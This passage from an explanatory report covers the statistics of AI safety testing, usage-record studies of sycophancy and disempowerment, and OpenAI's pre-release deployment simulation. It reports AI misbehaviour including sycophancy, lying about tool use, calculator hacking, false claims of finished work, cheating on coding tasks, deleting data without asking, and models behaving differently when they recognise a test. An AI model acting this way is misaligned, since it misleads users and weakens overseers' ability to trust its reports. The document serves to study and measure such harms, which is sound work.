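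The score counts every failed trial, though, including repeated failures on the same scenario. A developer learns much less from the tenth failure on a refund request than from the first, so the method's advantage at finding new problems could be smaller than these figures suggest. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that someone estimating an average may do better by testing more items with fewer trials each.

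One set of tests can serve both aims if the tester weights the results. Zhao points out that a tester can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in real use and still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But a case that is common in real use and rarely sampled in testing gets a very large weight. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes how to limit the weights by drawing some tests from the real distribution. If 20% of the tests are drawn this way, no result can have a weight above 5.

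### What to do when the harm rates are unknown

The best allocation depends on the harm rates, which the tests are meant to estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about auditing model outputs, where the ideal allocation depends on labels the auditor doesn't have yet. The usual solution is a pilot round, in which the tester runs a few tests in every context and uses the estimated harm rates to divide the remaining tests.

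Using the results of a small pilot without adjustment can make the estimate of H less accurate. With 50 pilot tests in each context, there is a 61% chance that none of the health tests will find harm. The formula would then assign no more tests to health. But with only 50 tests, health alone contributes a standard error of 0.021 to the estimate of H, which is larger than the total error from testing in proportion to use.

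A simple correction is to add one imaginary harmful conversation and one imaginary harmless one to each context's results. Suppose the pilot finds no harm in coding or health and two harmful conversations in companionship. The corrected harm rates are 1.9%, 1.9% and 5.8%, and the final allocation, including the pilot, is 254 conversations for coding, 476 for health and 270 for companionship. This allocation would give a standard error of about 0.0097, close to the ideal 0.0090, even though the estimated rate for coding is 19 times too high.

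Recent work on AI evaluation uses more careful versions of this idea:

- Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, pool the pilot results from all tasks, so that a task with no failures still gets a plausible estimate. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the variance by an average of 13% to 34% compared with equal numbers, depending on the budget.
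- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a smaller model answer each question ten times, and use its inconsistency to guess where the larger model's results will vary most. They report average savings of 23% of the labelling budget.
- *TS-Neyman* (2026) adjusts the allocation repeatedly as results come in.

These gains are useful but modest. Shen and colleagues calculate that a tester who knew the true rates could have reduced the variance by about 60%. In one of the 107 combinations, their method did slightly worse than dividing the tests equally. Like Liu and colleagues, they measured correct answers on subjects such as mathematics and science, where failures are common. Harmful conversations are much rarer, so a pilot of the same size would reveal less about them. The previous version's results could be a better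 starting point for testing a new version of a model, as long as the developer still tests every context in case the new version behaves differently.

### Small groups and minimum samples

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. The 5% harm rate in companionship could combine a 3% rate for most users with a 43% rate for a vulnerable group that accounts for one in twenty companionship conversations. That group's conversations would be 0.25% of all use. Testing in proportion to use would include two or three of them, and the best allocation would include about 19.

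The usual remedy is to treat the group as a separate context and guarantee it a minimum number of tests. With 100 tests, the developer could estimate the group's harm rate to within about ten percentage points. The remedy works only for groups that the developer has thought of and can identify or imitate in a test.

Setting a minimum number of tests per context reduces precision only slightly in the three-context example. Suppose the developer wants at least 300 tests in every context, enough to put the harm rate below 1% if none of them finds harm. The allocation becomes 300 in coding, 400 in health and 300 in companionship, and the standard error rises from 0.0090 to 0.0099. Minimums are harder to meet when the list of contexts is long, since 50 contexts with 300 tests each would need 15,000.

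Evaluation methods often include minimums for statistical reasons too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets minimums for the number of tests per group and for each group's estimated variance, so that a few lucky results can't remove a group from the test.

Hait gives a different rule for testers who need a separate, continuously updated confidence interval for every context, perhaps because they expect the usage shares to change. If every test costs the same, the rule divides tests roughly in proportion to the two-thirds power of the usual score, which makes the number of tests differ less between contexts. In the example, coding would get about 145 tests instead of 89.

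### Rare catastrophic harms

Suppose the developer adds a fourth context with 0.1% of use, a harm rate of one in a million and a severity of one million. It adds only 0.001 to the expected harm, about 2% of the new total. But its score in the allocation formula is 1.0, compared with 0.284 for the other three contexts combined, so it would take 779 of the 1,000 tests. The chance that at least one of those tests would find a harmful conversation is less than 0.1%, so the developer would learn almost nothing from them.

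Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates when a test without failures is informative. A tester needs 458 prompts without a failure to shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1% towards one of 0.5%. For rarer harms, the number grows in inverse proportion to the rate. If the original rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't shift the odds twofold towards half that rate.

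*RADE* leaves some severe harms out of the sum. If a harm cannot defensibly be measured in the same unit as the others, the developer sets a maximum acceptable probability for it instead of a severity weight. This prevents one very large weight from determining the whole allocation, but choosing the maximum is still a value judgement, and the developer still needs evidence that the harm's probability is below it.

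Ordinary sampling can't provide that evidence at very low rates. Frankl and colleagues reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software. Debug testing may make such software more reliable but can't demonstrate how reliable it has become, and operational testing would require too many tests to be feasible.

Targeted attempts to cause the harm can be much more informative per test, according to Kaur. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 ordinary benchmark prompts and the safe model once in 2,000, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both models, its failure is no evidence of which one is being tested. A developer that relies on such campaigns therefore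 needs to try them on models whose safety it already knows something about.

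## What usage records show about where harm is concentrated

A developer that runs its own chatbot can estimate usage shares and harm rates from real conversations. These conversations contain a lot of private material, and there are far too many for staff to read, so developers have other models read them.

### How a developer maps uses without reading the conversations

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

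1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. The tool turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The tool discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, explains that this model grades each description from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details).
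5. The tool arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings.

Staff see the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The researchers tested it on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That accuracy applies to topics. Judging whether a model flattered or misled someone is harder, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate Clio for such judgements. Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm, partly because the instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". The model will also report a problem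 in every conversation if the question requires it to name one.

Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends measuring prevalence by sorting conversations into fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

Discarding small clusters protects privacy but hides rare uses. The Good–Turing estimate uses the contexts that appear exactly once to calculate how much use a list of contexts misses. Clio removes these contexts before anyone sees the results, so an outsider can't calculate the estimate from published clusters. Anthropic could, because it switches off the size limits for safety investigations and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues don't consider Clio useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

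Clio is better at showing where existing safeguards fail. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's automatic safety filters flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning another model rated the cluster. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the filters flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged many harmless conversations about CVs and the fighting statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A tester looking for unknown failures could start with clusters like the role-play one.

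### Ranking by rate and ranking by count

A developer can rank contexts by the share of conversations in each that are harmful or by the number of harmful conversations each produces, and the two rankings can differ. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In 37,657 of these (6%), the user asked what they should do in their own life. An automatic grader checked these for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), such as telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

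Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations. Spirituality made up less than 5%, according to *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), ThePrint's news report on the full study. The report also states that there were three times as many conversations about relationships as about spirituality, which implies that spirituality made up about 4%.

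| | Relationships | Spirituality | All other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of guidance conversations | 12% | 4% | 84% |
| Number of conversations | 4,520 | 1,510 | 31,630 |
| Sycophancy rate | 25% | 38% | 5% |
| Sycophantic conversations | 1,130 | 570 | 1,690 |

Relationships produced about twice as many sycophantic conversations as spirituality, and a third of the total. Anthropic therefore concentrated its training on relationships.

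This choice makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of cases and all cases are equally bad. A developer that wants to limit the risk to any one user would start with spirituality instead.

Severity could change the order again. ThePrint reports that 94% of legal conversations in the study were rated high-stakes, along with 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about money. Health was the largest domain, with 27% of guidance conversations, or about 10,200. If its sycophancy rate was 5%, the average outside the two worst domains, about 510 of those conversations were sycophantic. Health would then overtake relationships if a sycophantic conversation about health were a little more than twice as harmful as one about relationships. Even at equal severity, the allocation formula for estimating total harm would give health slightly more tests than relationships, because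 so many more people ask about it.

The ranking also depends on which failure the developer measures. Relationship conversations averaged 22 turns, and users pushed back against Claude in 21% of them. Parenting conversations averaged fewer than seven turns, with pushback in only 7.9%, according to ThePrint. A wrong answer about infant care can harm a parent who immediately accepts it, even if Claude doesn't flatter them. Parenting might therefore rank much higher if the developer counted factual errors or missing warnings instead of sycophantic replies. Missing warnings were common. Even among very high-stakes conversations, Claude acknowledged its limits in only 72%.

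### Training on relationship advice, and the tests Anthropic planned

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. Users pushed back more in relationship conversations (21%, against an average of 15%), which the company suggests contributed to the high rate of sycophancy there.

However, most of the difference must come from something other than pushback in these conversations, perhaps that users tell Claude only one side of a quarrel. If pushback had the same effect in every domain, a pushback rate of 21% would produce a sycophancy rate of about 11%, well below the 25% that Anthropic found.

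Anthropic used the patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To check the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved across the other guidance domains.

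Many other things changed between the two versions, and no control model received the same training without the relationship conversations. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary relationship conversations halved from 25%.

Anthropic also said it planned to create evaluations for high-stakes questions in law, parenting, health and finance, though it is unclear whether these have appeared. It had found people asking Claude about immigration, medication doses and credit card debt, and some said they used it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. The sycophancy ranking gives no extra weight to people with nobody else to ask, a weakness these evaluations would address.

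### Conversations that could undermine a user's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could undermine a user's judgement in one of three ways:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
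- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner whatever Claude writes.

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type was reality distortion, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, followed by value judgement distortion at 1 in 2,100 and action distortion at 1 in 6,000, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases varied greatly by domain.

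| Domain | Share of all conversations | Moderate or severe potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 8–9.5% |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 5–6% |
| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5–6% |
| Legal and government | Under 8% | 3% |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% |
| Education and career | 38% | Under 1% |
| Software development | 40% | Near 0% |

All figures are approximate. Where the rate is a range, the lower figure comes from the paper's text and the higher from the chart in Anthropic's summary. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because a conversation can belong to several domains.

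The ranking by count is less clear than the ranking by rate. If the relationships and lifestyle category made up only 3% to 4% of all conversations, it would produce the same number of flagged conversations as business and finance. Some of the flagged business conversations might also be about relationships, for instance when two friends run a company together.

The rates also depend on the grader's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If a person rated a conversation as mild and the grader rated it as moderate, the ratings would count as close agreement, even though the grader's error would add a case to the table. The differences between domains are probably too large for such errors to explain, unless the grader rates emotional conversations more harshly than technical ones.

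The low rate for software applies only to disempowerment. In the *DecepEval* experiments, models often cheated on coding tasks when they had a reason to, and a search for disempowerment wouldn't detect that cheating.

These cases also differ from the manipulation tested by Akbulut and colleagues, who gave the model a side to argue for. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study usually asked Claude for the verdicts and scripts, and Claude provided them. A test that instructs a model to manipulate people could miss this failure. The tester would have to imitate a user who keeps asking for confirmation to find it.

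The user's situation matters as well as the domain. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, depended on Claude, felt attached to it or treated it as an authority. A developer could use these factors to group relationship conversations by risk.

### What a sample in proportion to use would miss

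If a tester drew 1,000 conversations at random from this traffic, about 400 would involve software, where Sharma and colleagues found almost no disempowerment potential. At most 80 would be about relationships and lifestyle, and about six of those would show moderate or severe potential. With six cases in 80, the 95% confidence interval for the rate in that domain would be about 3.5% to 15%, so the tester couldn't tell whether the rate was much higher for relationships than for health.

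The sample would probably contain few or no severe cases, with a 47% chance of including no severe reality distortion and an 85% chance of including no severe action distortion. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion daily.

A tester who divided the 1,000 conversations equally among relationships, health, and society and culture would expect about 60 moderate or severe cases, compared with at most about 19 in the random sample. But the tester would learn nothing about harms that occur mainly in other domains.

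### Why user ratings are a poor guide

Claude's users can give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer that used thumbs-down ratings to find harmful contexts would tend to overlook these conversations.

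However, ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that Claude had actually distorted a user's actions or value judgements. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it immediately. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The ratings don't prove that users prefer replies that undermine their judgement, because people choose whether to leave a rating and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about training on user approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score how good an answer is. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering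 replies were. Training with such a model might therefore leave the problem roughly unchanged.

Most outcomes don't appear in the conversations, so even an accurate grader would miss them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the main sample and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to mention it. Conversations also don't show what a user would have done without the model. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

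### How usage shares differ between companies

Both studies cover only Claude, and people use other chatbots differently. According to OpenAI, three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's research, reports that about 73% of messages had nothing to do with work by July of that year. According to United Nations University, programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. A developer that relied on Claude's usage shares to estimate ChatGPT's would greatly overestimate how much of ChatGPT's use involves software.

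The same three uses still led in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use and had reached 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Testing only in English would therefore leave out the language that most users usually write in.

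A usage share also depends on how researchers define the context. Relationships made up 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's study, but about 0.7% of conversations in the guidance study (12% of the 6% that sought guidance). Sharma and colleagues' category also included lifestyle, and its share could have been as high as 8%. A developer that took a usage share from one study and a harm rate from another could easily misestimate the expected harm several-fold. Broad categories cause a similar problem, since "practical guidance" could include both a bread recipe and a question about a drug overdose.

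Shares are also less precise for small categories. OpenAI bases its published series on 100,000 messages a month and warns in its data guide that figures for small groups vary more. If 1.9% of the messages concern relationships, the sample contains about 1,900 of them. That would average 19 per country if they came from 100 countries, which is far too few to study a harm that occurs in 1% of cases.

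### High stakes in ordinary work

In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, three outside institutions designed studies of Claude's usage records and received grouped results without seeing any conversations. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. Such delegation was most common when people sought professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

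High stakes are so common that they can't, on their own, narrow the choice to a small set of contexts. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, users set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output before using it, so high stakes also don't mean that people blindly follow the model.

The pilot also showed how sensitive the method is to the wording of questions. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read and check. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one question from the University of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the tool.

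### Uses that the records leave out

The chatbot studies mostly cover people using a company's own consumer product. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, though OpenAI publishes separate data on businesses. According to OpenAI's description of the project (2026), the data also exclude people who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training, so the figures can't show how often teenagers ask for relationship advice.

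Agents need separate usage records because they carry out tasks with less supervision. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Because the study covers only a coding agent, it can't show how people use agents that shop, negotiate or answer customers' complaints.

Existing safeguards also affect what the records contain. Anthropic bans political campaigning with Claude, and most of the election-related activity it removed before the 2024 American elections was campaigning. Political persuasion may therefore be rare in Claude's records because of the ban, even though experiments show that models can be good at it. If a developer relaxed such a rule, or a competitor never had one, persuasion's share of usage could rise quickly. Safeguards also affect harm rates. A low rate may mean that a context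 is safe or that the developer has trained the model to behave well there, in which case the context still needs tests to check that the training keeps working.

Graders can add their own exclusions. Sharma and colleagues removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they didn't think a model should empower someone to do harm. This exclusion suits a study of users' own judgement, but it leaves out cases where the victim is someone else, such as the target of a scam.

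Usage records also go out of date. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest domains. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to report, so the remaining problems made up a larger share of the sample.

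A new capability has no usage records until people start using it. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It had tried to identify the risks before the release but didn't expect to have found them all. After the launch, the company ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and used the results to improve its safeguards and act against accounts that broke its rules.

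## Replaying real conversations through a model before release

Usage records describe how people used a model that is already out. A developer can also feed those conversations to an unreleased model, measure how often it misbehaves, and use that rate to forecast its behavior in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) explains how OpenAI does this, using a method called deployment simulation. The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

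### How the simulation works

1. The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes the rest. If someone asked three questions about a pension and the sample picked the second, what remains is the first question, the old model's answer to it, and the second question.
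3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grader (another model with fixed instructions) then counts each known kind, and those rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

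The last step makes it possible to check the method against real use, which most safety tests don't allow. A score of 95% on a set of hard prompts doesn't imply any particular failure rate in real use, so the score can't be shown to be wrong by measuring that rate.

### Sampling contexts instead of choosing them

With this method, nobody has to decide whether finance matters more than health, because every domain and language in the sampled traffic appears roughly in proportion to its use, including domains that no tester would have thought of. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends on the size of the sample and how well the audit detects problems in it.

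Replaying logged conversations tests uses in proportion to their frequency, with the log serving as the operational profile. Like other testing of this kind, it can miss failures in less common uses. If 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, as in OpenAI's 2025 figures for ChatGPT, a sample of 200,000 contains about 3,800 of them. A failure that affects one in 1,000 of those would appear about four times and add only 1.9 per 100,000 to the overall rate, an increase that developers might not notice. Williams and colleagues report one overall rate for each kind of misbehaviour and don't break it down by domain, although harm rates can differ greatly between domains. A developer could sort the same replies by domain with little extra work.

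It could also sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. OpenAI's related tool, LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

The developer still chooses the product, the period to sample from and the behaviours to grade. The period mattered because misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

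### How well the forecasts did

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The hard prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%).

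Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed on them, so they predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the hard prompts seven. When the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, neither method did much better than guessing (8 and 9 correct out of 14). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

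Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. This is only slightly better than the 0.87 from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. Both correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and stay that way from model to model.

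### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would beat that simple assumption. It did not (p = 0.66; a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

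| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

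The simulation did best where behaviour changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the old rates for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. A developer can't know in advance which group a behaviour will fall into, and so can't choose between the simulation and the old rates on that basis.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, so a developer that had relied on these forecasts to approve the release would have expected too little harm.

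To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the simulation, for example from tools that respond differently. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Changes in what people asked mattered less, and with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

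The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the hard prompts. The April forecasts clearly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006) but not the old rates. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected an error that had understated the hard prompts' accuracy. The simulation still beat the hard prompts, but more narrowly (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat this final result as confirmation.

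A forecast that matches the outcome also can't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all cases of emotional reliance, it will miss them before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The evidence on finding new problems is thin but encouraging. Calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running the simulation then. For GPT-5.4, their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. That rules out new kinds of misalignment that occur in more than roughly 3 per 100,000 conversations, if the audit always catches a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

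### What the sample leaves out

The main study excluded business accounts, companies that reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and the coding agent Codex. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's own staff, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would therefore miss the broker's app in the first section, which quietly favours its own fund. It would also miss a shop's sales assistant, even though the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that a company's instructions to persuade can matter more than the choice of model.

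The study also covered only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card, or published report on a model's tests, that OpenAI released in August with ChatGPT's new default models. The company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of usage. The card's list of contents includes hard prompts and simulated users but no deployment simulation.

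If a new model can do something the old one couldn't, people will start conversations unlike any in the log. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a jump in capability. Anthropic faced this problem when it first let Claude operate a computer.

Replaying conversations also can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a week on a service with a billion weekly conversations. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for severe, rare harms.

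For manipulation, the most important limitation is that the simulation ends with the model's reply, which no person reads. If someone writes a grader for manipulative tactics, the simulation can measure the model's propensity to use them, but not whether they work. Of the 20 kinds, the closest to manipulation is emotional reliance, which the researchers define as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between user and assistant. Its real rate was three times the forecast.

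Stopping after one reply could also miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but the graders labelled only single replies, so this is weak evidence about a model that slowly wins someone's trust. The earlier turns also come from the old model. If the new model would have flattered the user from the first message, the simulation starts too late to show how that would have affected the conversation.

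### Coding agents and later system cards

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

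To test realism, a judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the help available. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees.

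OpenAI has since used the method for several releases. When it simulated GPT-5.5 as an internal coding agent, it found more misaligned behaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories. *GPT 5.5*, an outside review of that model's system card, notes that a greater readiness to act could explain the increase but still counts it as backsliding. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce unsafe content, but expected lower rates in the real product because the forecast left out the other safeguards around the model.

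For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations and internal coding work. On ChatGPT, it forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than with GPT-5.5. In coding, it forecast more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's real use inside the company later showed an increase of similar size. This is one of the few checks on a forecast outside the original study.

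OpenAI did not do the equivalent check for GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT. It had changed its simulation so much since making those forecasts that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates, and it promised to do better for future cards. This is a serious gap because the method's main advantage over other tests is that its forecasts can be checked against real rates and shown to be wrong.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. GPT-6 Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI regards the result as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work differs.

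### Models that recognise a test

A model may also be less likely to recognize replayed real conversations as a test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently, so a good result may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for any thoughts about how someone would grade or monitor it. The table gives the share of transcripts each measure flagged.

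| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Model states that it is being tested | Model reasons about grading or monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The first column partly reflects obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions, which a model could notice without changing its behaviour. The other two columns are more worrying. The researchers had a monitor rate how much such reasoning affected the model's decisions, and the ratings were far higher in the scheming and cheating tests than in real or simulated conversations.

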